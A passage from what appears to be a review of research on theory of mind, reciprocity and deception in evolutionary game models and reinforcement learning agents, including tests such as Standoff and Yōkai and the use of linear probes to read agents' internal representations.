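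Reciprocators in the Game Generator did better than selfish players when each pair played nine rounds and fewer than about 30 percent of actions were mistakes. More mistakes made selfish players harder to identify, so cooperation required longer relationships. Reciprocators usually recognised a selfish partner within a few rounds but took much longer to distinguish an altruist from another reciprocator, since both start by helping.

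These results concern direct reciprocity, in which players help those who have helped them. In indirect reciprocity, players help those they have seen help others, so cooperation can develop between players who never meet twice. The reciprocator can do this with the same method, applying Bayes' rule to what it observes as well as to what happens to it. When players met only once but often saw what others did, reciprocators again became the most common type. They also identified altruists faster, because they could see which players helped those already known to be selfish.

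A simple reputation system that marks down everyone who refuses to help would also punish reciprocators for refusing to help selfish people. If Carol refuses to help Dave, and everyone knows that Dave is selfish, her reputation doesn't suffer, because people expect a reciprocator to refuse. Models of indirect reciprocity often need an explicit rule for such cases, but here the judgment follows from considering why Carol refused.

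Cooperation based on reputation survived even when more than 20 percent of actions were mistakes, as long as enough actions were public. But selfish players took over once observers misperceived at least 7.5 percent of actions. Misperceptions do more harm because they make players disagree about each other, whereas a mistaken action misleads everyone in the same way. If Carol helps Dave but Bob thinks he saw her refuse, Bob thinks worse of her than the others do and wrongly assumes they agree with him. When he then refuses to help her, the others see an unprovoked refusal and begin to distrust him. Gossip might correct such disagreements, but the players in this model cannot talk.

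### Against tit-for-tat and extortion

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues could compare the reciprocator directly with well-known strategies. Besides constant cooperation and constant defection, these were its rivals:

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | Copies the co-player's last move |
| **Generous tit-for-tat** | Does the same, but still cooperates after 66% of defections |
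| **Win-stay-lose-shift** | Repeats its last move if the co-player cooperated, and otherwise switches |
| **Forgiver** | Retaliates once against a defection, then cooperates again |
| **Extortion** | Cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the co-player, and takes the larger part of the gain |

The population now had 100 members. Without the reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay-lose-shift when both players moved at once, and Forgiver when they took turns. Both needed long games and few mistakes, and constant defection was the most common strategy in most other conditions. When present, the reciprocator became the most common type under nearly all conditions, except when games were very short, cooperation brought little benefit, or mistakes were very frequent. The other cooperative strategies collapsed once the error rate rose above 10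 percent, while the reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate.

Extortion, which can also arise between learning neural networks, did not become common. The version in this tournament starts by defecting and never cooperates after both players have defected, so two extortioners who make no mistakes defect against each other for the whole game. Extortioners therefore earn less as they become more common.

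The reciprocator copes with mistakes by weighing a defection against everything that came before it. In the example with Bob and Alice, one refusal at the start made Bob 93 percent sure that she was selfish. If she had given three times first, he would put that probability at about 0.02 percent after the same refusal and treat the refusal as a mistake. Generous tit-for-tat is just as likely to forgive a stranger as a partner of many years. Win-stay-lose-shift keeps returning to cooperation with a constant defector, who exploits it in half of all rounds.

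However, all these rivals remember only the previous round, so some of the reciprocator's advantage may come from its longer memory and not from attributing motives. A strategy that only counted a partner's past defections could also learn to ignore a rare one, though it would have trouble with justified refusals, which a reciprocator can interpret. The tournament did not include such a strategy, so nobody knows how much attributing motives helps beyond having a longer memory.

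The reciprocator also has an unusual amount of information. The types it considers possible are exactly those in the tournament, so it never meets a player whose way of choosing it hasn't considered. Its calculations don't reduce its payoff, and it decides as quickly as tit-for-tat, whereas the sophisticated negotiators in Berends's simulation did badly because of the time they took.

### Whether inference or concern does the work

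A reciprocator infers other players' types and cares about players of its own type, while a selfish player does neither. Without the inference, a reciprocator becomes either an altruist or a player that helps based on a fixed guess, and selfish players exploit both.

A player who understands others but has no concern for them always defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the best response to whatever move it predicts. Players at every order of theory of mind would do the same in Devaine and colleagues' model. Repeating the game doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tests artificial agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the best strategy against a partner who typically cooperates is to defect unconditionally, so predicting this partner perfectly would only make an agent more confident in exploiting it.

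A selfish player that expects a tit-for-tat partner to retaliate has good reason to cooperate, because steady cooperation against tit-for-tat earns far more than steady defection. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not include such players in their tournament, where selfish players consider only the payoff from the current decision. The tournament therefore shows that inference combined with concern for others beats short-sighted selfishness, but not that cooperation requires such concern.

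A selfish player can profit from making others cooperate. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) describes two players stuck in mutual defection. Each would get 1 if both cooperated, but a player who defected alone would get 1.25 and leave the other with −0.25. A third player, who knows what the two want, changes the payoffs so that a lone defector gets only 0.75 and the other gets 0.25. Both now prefer to cooperate whatever the other does, and the third player takes a tenth of what they earn. The third player can work out which payoffs to change because it understands their preferences, but it also needs the power to change them, which most individuals lack.

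In other models, concern for others itself depends on theory of mind. Guilt-averse agents dislike giving others less than they expected, which requires some idea of what the others expected. Earlier evolutionary models included guilt without theory of mind, whereas *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds this aversion into the rewards of learning agents that infer others' expectations. It makes little sense to ask whether guilt or theory of mind produces the cooperation in these agents, since their guilt could not arise without that inference.

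The reciprocator's initial trust matters too. Suppose Bob and Alice are both reciprocators, but each starts out thinking the other is a reciprocator with a probability of only 20 percent, and selfish or an altruist with 40 percent each. Giving is then worth 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so both keep. Each expected a reciprocator to keep as often as a selfish player would, so seeing the other keep rules out only the altruist. Their belief that the other is a reciprocator rises towards one third but never exceeds it, so they go on keeping, although each would gladly help if they knew the other was a reciprocator. Even a mistaken gift would not change this, because they think a selfish player is as likely to make one as a reciprocator.

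Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues varied the initial belief and report that their results did not depend on its exact value. One likely reason is that the stakes in the Game Generator vary. Even a suspicious reciprocator will do a favour that doesn't lower its own payoff, which distinguishes it from a selfish player, who has no reason to prefer that favour to doing nothing. In a single fixed game, initial trust could matter much more. Lenaerts and colleagues' successful centipede players had a similar advantage, since their optimism gave cooperation time to benefit them.

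The need for theory of mind is least certain in the Game Generator, where the reciprocator wasn't tested against a simpler kind of reciprocity. The actions carry no labels, but a player could count any costly help as cooperation and help those who had given it. In Qi's simulations, a roughly similar strategy did almost as well as inferring motives unless players were unsure how others saw the payoffs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the reciprocator beat a player that tries to keep its own and its partner's total payoffs equal, but that player doesn't try to identify cooperators.

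### When selfish players can hide their motives

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player cannot pass as a reciprocator without behaving like one, because others judge it by its actions. This holds for the short-sighted selfish players in their model, but a more patient selfish player could behave like a reciprocator until the last round. In the game where each player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 3, two reciprocators earn 20 points each over ten rounds. A mimic that gives in the first nine rounds but not the tenth earns 21, and its partner earns 17. Nobody could tell the mimic from a reciprocator by its behaviour before the tenth round, because until then the two act identically.

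*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how the ability to hide motives evolves along with the motives themselves. Each individual inherits a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Its preferences determine how it plays, but they need not match its payoffs. For example, it might prefer mutual cooperation even when defection would earn more. Selection acts on the payoffs minus a penalty that rises with the level of sophistication.

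When two players of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one deceives the other with some probability. A successful deceiver sees exactly what the other player wants and can make them believe anything about what it will do. The victim makes the best response to this false belief. If the deception fails, or if both players have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium, in which neither can get an outcome they prefer by changing strategy alone.

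Heller and Mohlin prove that even with deceivers this powerful, a stable population in almost any game must play efficiently, meaning that every pair earns the highest possible total. Suppose the most sophisticated players earned less than they could when they met each other. A few equally sophisticated mutants could then play efficiently among themselves while treating everyone else exactly as those players do. The mutants would recognise each other, because equals can see each other's preferences, so they would earn more and spread through what economists call a secret handshake.

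A similar argument applies to encounters between different types. If every type did better with its own kind than with others, any type that became slightly more common would meet its own kind more often, earn more and become more common still, so the mixture would not last.

Efficient populations are not always stable, however. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, imagine a population of unsophisticated players who cooperate with anyone willing to cooperate and defect against anyone else. An equally unsophisticated defector can't hide what it wants, so it gets only 1. A sophisticated deceiver gets 5 when it succeeds, 2 more than the cooperators get from each other. If it succeeds with probability $q$ and its sophistication costs $k$, it gains about $2q - k$. Cooperation is therefore stable only if

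$$\frac{k}{q} > 2.$$

If deception works half the time, sophistication has to lower a player's payoff by more than 1 point per game. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of $k/q$ over all levels the effective cost of deception, and show that in a wide class of games it has to exceed the gain from cheating. If it doesn't, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable population. The theorem doesn't establish what happens then, but cooperators, deceivers and defectors might replace each other in an endless cycle.

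In the stable populations, everyone has the lowest level of sophistication, plays the same action and deceives no one. A more sophisticated player would lose fitness by maintaining an ability it never used. The risk of being deceived therefore isn't enough to explain why intelligence would persist. In this model, an arms race in sophistication can occur only while a population is unstable, or in special games where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

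Rock-paper-scissors is a game of this second kind. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, more sophisticated players always beat less sophisticated ones, and three levels cost 0, 0.6 and 1.3 points. If they make up 30, 30 and 40 percent of the population, each level ends up with −0.7:

| Level | Share | Average from games | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30% | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| **2** | 30% | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
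| **3** | 40% | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

All three levels do equally well, so they can coexist as long as the drawbacks of still higher levels outweigh their benefits. But everyone would be better off if nobody had developed any sophistication, since their average payoff would then be 0.

The result that only efficient populations are stable depends on players of equal sophistication being able to see each other's preferences. In an earlier draft with the same title, Heller and Mohlin (2015) also considered the case in which such players cannot. The secret handshake then fails because the mutants cannot recognise each other, and inefficient outcomes such as mutual defection can be stable. The reciprocators described above have to infer each other's preferences from behaviour, which takes several rounds and leaves them vulnerable to the patient mimic.

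Heller and Mohlin mention that a player's level in the model could also stand for social status, with higher-ranking players sometimes able to force lower-ranking ones to act as they want. The mathematics is the same under this interpretation, so the model applies to any form of power over others that requires resources. Theory of mind is relevant only if it is the source of that power.

### Deceivers and investigators

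The victims in Heller and Mohlin's model never become suspicious, however often others deceive them. *The evolution of deception*, by Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), includes players who investigate. It uses the public goods game, in which each member of a group can contribute to a common pot, which is then multiplied and divided equally among everyone. If five people each contribute 1 and the pot triples, each gets back 3. If one keeps their money, everyone gets 2.4, including the free-rider, who paid nothing.

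Punishers can limit the number of ordinary free-riders by fining them. Deceivers are free-riders who pose as contributors, so the punishers leave them alone. Deceiving reduces the deceiver's payoff by an amount that depends on the mental effort it takes, the risk of giving oneself away and the deceiver's skill at communicating. Sarkadi and colleagues found that cooperation could recover when some players interrogated suspected deceivers, and when enforcement dealt with both open and disguised free-riding case by case instead of through a central authority.

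Better detection of defectors may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Physics Today's *The cost and benefit of deception* (2015) reports on a simulation by Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc in which cooperators who could detect defectors lost ground to defectors who gave up some of their payoff to disguise themselves.

Deceivers and investigators in these models follow fixed strategies, but *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) gives them different levels of theory of mind and lets them evolve. Investigators had to reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them. Deceivers who reasoned more deeply could then escape, so the advantage alternated between the two groups. This cycle also depended on population size and on how strongly agents copied successful others. It resembles Mohlin's Machiavellian games, in which each additional step of reasoning beats the previous one. If each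 level also lowers fitness, honest societies are at a disadvantage because their investigators need one more level than the deceivers.

### From deception to distrust

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) examines deception and suspicion that nobody has programmed as strategies. It models a buyer and a seller who each maximise their own rewards. An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it, and walking farther reduces the buyer's reward. The seller watches, then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer buys one of them. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices. The seller knows the distances but not the values.

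The simplest buyer ignores the seller and takes whichever fruit is worth the walk. The simplest seller assumes it faces such a buyer. If the buyer walks 8 steps to the apple when the orange is only 2 steps away, the seller infers that the apple is worth more than 8 to the buyer and prices it just below 8.

A more sophisticated buyer anticipates this. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. An honest buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer and charges about that much, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1. A deceptive buyer takes the apple instead and loses 0.5. Most buyers would take an apple that close, so the seller learns little and prices both fruits at about 5. The buyer then buys the orange and gains 4.5, for a total of 4. Taking the apple hides how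 much the buyer likes oranges. This deception requires second-order reasoning, because the buyer has to consider what the seller will think they want.

The next seller up expects this trick. When the apple is very close, a devious buyer would take it whichever fruit they preferred, so this seller ignores the choice and charges the same for both. When the buyer walks a long way to the apple, the seller takes this as strong evidence that they want it, because a devious buyer would go that far only for a fruit they valued highly. An even more sophisticated buyer gains hardly anything more, because they find only small opportunities when the fruits are at nearly equal distances and otherwise have to behave much like the buyer one level below. The benefits of deeper reasoning therefore level off, as they did in Devaine and colleagues' hide-and-seek, although here the main reason is that a sceptical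 seller leaves a buyer few chances to gain by deception.

Alon and colleagues emphasise that theory of mind alone does not make these agents deceptive. The buyer misleads the seller because the seller would charge more if it knew the truth. If the two shared their earnings equally, the price would no longer matter to either, and the buyer would lose by walking to the wrong fruit. The researchers also set the agents' depth of reasoning instead of letting it evolve or be learned, and the agents then calculate the best plan. The simulation shows that deception and scepticism follow from theory of mind and conflicting interests, but not that selection or training would produce theory of mind.

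Some corvids, the family of birds that includes crows and jays, behave in a comparable way. In experiments by Nicola Clayton and Nathan Emery that Alon and colleagues cite, these birds took steps to protect their hidden food if another bird had been watching, but only if they had stolen food themselves. They may have used their own experience of stealing to anticipate what the onlooker would do, much as the apes in the goggles experiments seem to have used their own experience of seeing.

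The sceptical seller would ignore useful information from an honest buyer. In *Between prudence and paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues found that agents who reason too deeply for their opponents become paranoid, and lose both trust and reward. Alon's summary of the study (2023) describes a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Very deep reasoners became paranoid when they met players who chose at random. Each agent assumes that its opponent reasons exactly one level below it, so the deep reasoner looks for a plan behind random offers. An agent that also considered simpler opponents, as Devaine and colleagues' players do, might avoid this mistake.

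A shallow reasoner cannot correctly infer the intentions of someone who reasons more deeply, but it may still notice that something is wrong. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), agents check whether their opponent's behaviour fits any opponent they can imagine. If it doesn't, they can suspect deception without understanding how it works, as a customer might walk away from an offer that seems too good to be true. This could weaken the arms race, since a potential victim would not always need to reason more deeply than the deceiver.

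In *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues had pairs of people play a game in which each player chose one of 24 actions arranged in a circle and scored a point for being exactly one step ahead of the other. Before they chose, one player announced an action. If announcements were truthful, the players could take turns scoring, and those who cooperated finished faster and earned more points. Most players lied anyway, and they usually reasoned no further than second-order theory of mind. They evidently understood each other well enough to mislead, but this didn't lead them to cooperate.

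## Whether reinforcement learning agents pass tests of theory of mind

In the evolutionary models, researchers decide how each type of player reasons about others. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually starts with random weights and learns only from rewards, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it has learned about its co-players. One way is to adapt tests that psychologists use with apes and children. Agents can pass simple versions after long practice on the same task, but there is much less evidence that they can handle new situations or unfamiliar co-players.

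### A contest over food in a grid world

Rabinowitz and colleagues had trained a network that only watches other agents and predicts what they will do. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent that has to act for itself could learn to take account of what another agent sees. They adapted the experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food.

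Their world is a square grid containing a subordinate, a dominant and one piece of food. Only the subordinate learns. It gets 1,000 points for taking food the dominant can't see and loses 1,000 for taking food the dominant can see. The loss represents the likely punishment. The subordinate also loses 0.1 points per step. An episode ends when it takes the food or after 100 steps, so it loses only 10 points if it never takes the food.

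The subordinate starts somewhere in the leftmost column, while the dominant and the food appear at random in a five-by-five area. Each agent has a 180-degree field of vision. The smaller of the two grids has 11 rows and 25 × 24 × 4 × 11 = 26,400 starting layouts: 25 places for the dominant, 24 remaining places for the food, four directions for the dominant to face and 11 starting places for the subordinate. Once the subordinate moves, there are more than a million possible situations.

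The network receives grids of zeros and ones that mark the agents, the food and the area the subordinate can currently see. One layer detects local patterns in these grids. Two more layers combine the result with the directions the agents face, and a memory layer keeps information about things that are no longer in view. The network then estimates the value $Q$ of each action $a$ in situation $s$ from two parts, the value $V$ of the situation and the advantage $A$ of the action:

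$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \max_{a'} A(s,a').$$

If a situation is worth 950, the best action gets a value of 950, and an action whose advantage is 3 points lower gets 947. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value, but in training it acts at random, all the time at first and 10 percent of the time later.

Labash and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the world. With self-centred vision, the grid turned with the subordinate, as a person's view does, while map-centred vision always kept north at the top. Actions could also be self-centred (forward, backward, left, right) or map-centred (north, south, east, west). They trained agents with each of the four combinations for 20 million steps and then tested them on every starting layout.

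Agents with self-centred vision and actions did best, taking the food in 93.4 percent of the layouts where it was safe and avoiding it in 99.3 percent of those where it was not. Agents with map-centred vision and actions scored 78.5 and 95.9 percent, and those with map-centred vision but self-centred actions scored similarly. Agents with self-centred vision but map-centred actions took only 32.6 percent of the safe food, since their input didn't directly show which way they were facing. The figures for safe food are more informative, because an agent that never moved would avoid the dangerous food every time.

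Map-centred vision was better for judging what the dominant could see. The researchers trained a similar network only to answer whether the dominant could see the food. With map-centred vision, it was right more than 90 percent of the time after four passes through the data, compared with only about 83 percent after 20 passes with self-centred vision. An agent's score in the game therefore also depends on how easily it can turn its judgement into movement, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to take the dominant's perspective.

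### A rule about geometry

The grid contains no obstacles, so the dominant sees the food unless the food is behind it. Let $d$ and $f$ be the positions of the dominant and the food, and $o$ a single step in the direction the dominant faces. The food is visible to the dominant if

$$(f-d)\cdot o \geq 0.$$

If the dominant is at (3, 3) and faces north, $o$ is (0, 1). For food at (5, 2), the result is (2, −1) · (0, 1) = −1, so the food is behind the dominant and safe to take.

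An agent can learn this comparison without a concept of seeing. Suppose a lamp replaced the dominant and spoiled any food in its light. With the same rewards, the agent could learn the same behaviour, even though a lamp cannot see.

The subordinate also never has to predict what the dominant will do. The dominant doesn't learn, move or compete for the food, and the reward depends on the dominant's field of view. A subordinate chimpanzee, by contrast, benefited from anticipating where its rival would go.

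A chimpanzee that takes a rival's perspective also has to work out lines of sight, so the agents' use of geometry doesn't rule out perspective-taking. But there is no evidence that the agents could apply what they learned to anything else. Each agent trained for twenty million steps, or at least 200,000 episodes, so on the smaller grid it practised each layout about eight times on average. It was then tested on the same layouts, whereas the chimpanzees had no such training.

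Labash and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that their agents reconstructed the dominant's view. Psychologists distinguish between knowing whether someone else sees an object (level 1) and knowing how it looks to them (level 2). The researchers call their agents' ability only "level 0", meaning level-1 behaviour after extensive training. They could tell from the activity of three of the four kinds of agent whether the dominant saw the food, but the activity of an agent that used the geometric rule would also contain this information. The experiment does show that rewards alone can teach a network to respond to another agent's line of sight.

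### The shortcut argument

Three of the five researchers later included their own experiment in a broader critique, *Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022), which argues that many apparent successes of artificial agents could be due to shortcuts. These are simple decision rules that earn a high score without the process the researchers wanted to study. An image classifier, for instance, may recognise an object by its usual background. Tests of theory of mind are especially vulnerable because training rewards only points, so it does not push an agent to infer anything about others if the agent can earn those points without doing so.

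Aru and colleagues suggest possible shortcuts for several well-known tasks. When three agents have to cover three landmarks, each might infer where the others are heading or might go by the starting positions. In iterated games, an agent might predict its co-player's policy or play something like tit-for-tat. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, agents might reason about what their partners believe or exploit statistical regularities in the game. Aru and colleagues claim only that the agents could have used these shortcuts, not that they did.

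This is the behaviour-rule objection to the ape experiments, applied to reinforcement learning agents. Aru and colleagues acknowledge that adults also use shortcuts to understand others, particularly when busy with something else. So if an agent passes a test by using a shortcut, its success is weak evidence for theory of mind, but the shortcut does not show that the agent lacks it.

Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in more varied, open-ended worlds such as DeepMind's XLand, which contains a vast range of games, from fully cooperative to fully competitive. They point out that children don't learn about minds by taking the Sally–Anne test repeatedly. The test samples an ability that children developed elsewhere. Agents trained in XLand learned complex strategies, but Aru and colleagues say it is unknown whether these include theory of mind.

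A high average score across many games doesn't show whether an agent has theory of mind, because general skills such as exploring and reaching objects quickly may account for most of the score. Even in Robalino and Robson's new games, a player who ignored the co-player's preferences could usually choose correctly. Researchers need to look separately at situations where a shortcut and an understanding of others lead to different actions.

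Researchers can do this more rigorously with artificial agents than with apes, whose inherited rules and past experience are largely unknown. If an agent starts with random weights, they can decide exactly what it experiences and leave certain situations out of its training.

### From simple cases to false beliefs

Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, reviewed 21 tasks from research on humans and animals as candidates for a set of grid worlds that share objects and controls. The tasks included the Sally–Anne test, the goggles experiment and penny hiding, in which a child hides a penny in one hand and tries to keep an adult from guessing which. The team wanted to find out whether success in one task correlates with success in others, and whether artificial agents master the tasks in a similar order to children. They left out tasks about emotions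 and figurative language, which are hard to translate into a grid.

*Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, by Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, describes one task in detail, a contest over food in an environment called Standoff. It is based on Penn and Povinelli's stricter version of the contest. The learner first looks for food alone, then competes with an opponent that has seen everything, and finally faces at least eight scenarios that differ in what the opponent has seen. The opponent is programmed to remember where it saw food and go for the best piece it knows about. Curtains hide the two from each other while they choose, so the learner can't just watch where the opponent goes.

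The learner and the puppet choose among five boxes, one with a large treat and one with a small treat. The puppet starts closer and wins any box they both choose. Suppose the puppet sees the small treat go into box 2 but doesn't see the large treat go into box 1. The learner should take the large treat, since the puppet doesn't know it exists. But if the treats then change places while the puppet's view is blocked, the puppet will go to box 2 for the small treat and find the large one, so the learner should take the small treat from box 1. Unlike the chimpanzees' contest, this requires the learner to work out what the puppet mistakenly believes as well as what it doesn't know.

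Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Standoff*, generated 296 sequences of such events and varied the timing and the boxes to produce 47,040 trials. They trained networks with memory to choose the right box. Networks trained on the full range of trials, including those with false beliefs, chose correctly at least 97 percent of the time.

By contrast, networks whose only opponents in training had seen everything did badly when they met opponents that had missed a treat or held a false belief, even though they had also practised on every kind of trial without an opponent. They did well in new situations mainly when the best treat was the same size as in training. They had apparently learned something like "if there is an opponent, take the small treat".

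The training gave the networks no reason to track what the opponent had seen. Every opponent knew where the treats were, so taking the small treat was always the same as taking the one the opponent wouldn't go for. A chimpanzee would have had years of experience with rivals that overlooked food. The experiment therefore shows that these networks didn't develop a belief-based strategy on their own, but it doesn't rule out that they could learn one from more suitable experience.

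A later study, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, provided some of this experience. For training, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda added opponents that did not know about a treat, and they kept opponents with false beliefs for the test. They also divided the task into steps, such as determining what the opponent sees, what it believes and which box it will choose. Hand-written rules for all the steps solved every trial. The researchers then replaced individual rules with small networks to find out which steps a network could learn from simple cases.

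After training with ignorant opponents, a network that had to work out the opponent's beliefs could also handle the harder trials. The network that had to determine when the opponent's view was blocked did worst. After training on simpler cases, it solved only 40 to 52 percent of the harder trials, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This is surprising, because the wall that blocks the opponent's view is visible in the input. The network learned only from whether the final choice of box was right, which may have made it hard to discover that the wall blocked the opponent's view. Making the network use the same weights for its own beliefs and the opponent's, much as people might put themselves in someone else's position, did not reliably help.

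Both studies used supervised learning, in which the researchers provide the correct answer after each trial, although Standoff also supports reinforcement learning. An agent that learns from rewards gets less information per trial, because it finds out only how good its own choice was. It therefore seems unlikely to generalise better from the same cases, but neither study tested this.

### Playing with strangers

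Researchers can also keep the game the same and change the co-player. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning agents play a cooperative card game with partners they haven't trained with. In the simplest version, two players have to group nine face-down cards by colour without talking. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then reveals or places a hint card. The partner sees which cards the player looked at, but not their colours.

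Suppose Anna looks at two cards and moves one next to the other. Her partner Ben can infer that the cards probably match, and if he already knows that one is blue, he can conclude that the other is too. He can also end the game early. Each of the four hint cards is worth 5 points if it is still face down when the players win, so they could theoretically score 20, whereas using all four hints correctly earns only 4. If Ben ends the game with the cards in the wrong groups, the players get a penalty. High scores therefore depend on how well players interpret each other's moves.

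Agents trained with a standard method scored 7.5 on average when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with agents from separate training runs of the same method, they scored only 1.6, and half of their decisions to end early were wrong. The best score between agents from separate runs was 4.8, achieved with a method called Other-Play. It randomly swaps the colours and rotates the board during training to stop agents from relying on arbitrary conventions, such as always collecting the blue cards on the left.

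In a small comparison, five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. They had to remember the cards they had looked at, whereas the software kept showing the agents the colours of cards they had already looked at. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues removed this aid, Other-Play scored 0, or 0.3 with a more powerful kind of memory.

The same kinds of method do much better in Hanabi. The strongest agents score 24.47 with strangers and 24.48 with copies of themselves, but the method that produced them came second to Other-Play in two-player Yōkai. A method's success in one game is therefore a poor predictor of how well it prepares agents to play with strangers in another.

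The results are harder to interpret as evidence about theory of mind. The drop in scores suggests that the agents' success with their own copies depended heavily on private conventions, which they could follow without considering what their partner believed. But even someone very good at understanding others might at first misread a stranger with arbitrary habits. Conversely, agents trained separately might coordinate well only because the same training method taught them the same rules.

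By November 2026, programs written by language models had overtaken the reinforcement learning agents at Yōkai. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play the game and improve them by testing each program with copies of itself. Programs from separate runs averaged up to 7.3 points together in the version with the memory aid and up to 6.9 without it, more than the people in the earlier comparison. Artificial players can therefore coordinate well with strangers in Yōkai, although agents trained on the game from scratch have not learned to.

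The language models' weights stayed the same throughout, so this is not evidence about what reinforcement learning on the game can produce. Chirra and colleagues read the programs that the models wrote for Yōkai and two other games, and found strategies that included predicting how a partner would respond. They could not have learned this from the scores alone.

### What a convincing test needs

A test of theory of mind has to include new kinds of situation in which the rules an agent might have learned lead to different choices. Random layouts that the agent hasn't seen before are not enough, because the geometric rule works for any arrangement of the dominant and the food in the grid of Labash and colleagues.

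Standoff makes it possible to construct such situations. Suppose the large treat starts in box 1 and the small one in box 2, and consider a learner that follows one of these rules:

- **Presence:** take the small treat if there is an opponent.
- **Seeing:** take the small treat if the opponent saw somebody place the large one, and otherwise take the large one.
- **Knowing:** take the small treat if the opponent knows where the large one is now, and otherwise take the large one.

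| What the opponent saw | Where it goes | Best choice | Presence | Seeing | Knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both treats being placed** | Box 1, with the large treat | Small | Right | Right | Right |
| **Only the small treat being placed** | Box 2, with the small treat | Large | Wrong | Right | Right |
| **Both being placed, but not a later swap** | Box 1, now with the small treat | Large | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
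| **Only the small treat being placed, and not a later swap** | Box 2, now with the large treat | Small | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Researchers could train an agent on the first two situations and test it on the other two. The third would then distinguish between seeing and knowing, and the fourth between knowing and believing. They would need to include swaps in other contexts during training, such as without an opponent, so that the agent doesn't fail merely because swaps are new to it.

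The co-players should also be unfamiliar to the agent. Standoff's puppet always follows the same program, so an agent could learn that program without learning anything about opponents in general. A stricter test could introduce an opponent that prefers the small treat and measure how quickly the agent adjusts after watching it choose. In cooperative games, the partners should be trained with different methods as well as in separate runs of the same method.

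To interpret an agent's failure, researchers need to know whether it can do everything else the task requires. They should check that it can find and remember the treats when it is alone, since navigation held back some of the subordinates in the grid world and memory held back the Yōkai players. Comparing what an agent does with what it can say or predict about others also helps. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on household tasks. The models answered 45 percent of direct questions about beliefs correctly on average, but couldn't reliably complete any of the hardest tasks.

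An agent could still pass all four situations in the table by following one rule, which is to avoid the box where the opponent last saw the best treat it knows about. A version of the goggles experiment that used walls instead of blindfolds would be harder to pass with such a rule. Michelson and colleagues left this experiment out of Standoff because it depends on learning from very few examples. It would be particularly informative with artificial agents, because researchers control everything the agent has seen before.

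## What trained networks represent about other agents

Behavioural tests often cannot rule out shortcuts, so researchers also examine and alter the activity inside agents' networks. Their experiments address three claims: that the network contains information about a co-player, that the policy uses this information to choose actions, and that the information amounts to a belief about another mind. Many experiments support the first claim. Only a few test whether the policy uses the information, and none described here shows that an agent attributes beliefs to others.

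### Linear probes

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity after they have finished training the network itself. The probe is not part of the agent and doesn't affect its behaviour, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out. If $h$ is the list of activities in one layer, the probe gives each possible answer $k$ the score

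$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose a layer has only two units, and the probe has learned to score "the co-player is going left" as the first activity minus the second, and "right" as the second minus the first. If the activities are 0.9 and 0.2, the scores are 0.7 and −0.7, and the probe answers "left". Researchers then count how often it is right in episodes that they did not use to train it.

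Researchers look for information in a network's activity with a probe, a classifier that they keep simple because a more powerful one could compute the answer itself. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict records of poker games, then tried to read the rank of a player's hand from its activity. A linear probe was right about 80 percent of the time, and a probe with an additional layer about 98 percent. The second probe may have done better because the network stores some of the information in a more complicated form, or because the probe did some of the calculation itself.

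A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Guessing among three equally common answers is right 33 percent of the time, but if one answer is correct in 99 percent of episodes, a probe that always gives it scores 99 percent without using the network's activity. Researchers also compare this probe with one trained on the raw input. A network without memory computes its activity entirely from its current observation, so the activity cannot contain information that the observation lacks. If the probe trained on the activity is still more accurate, the network has converted the information into a form that is easier to read.

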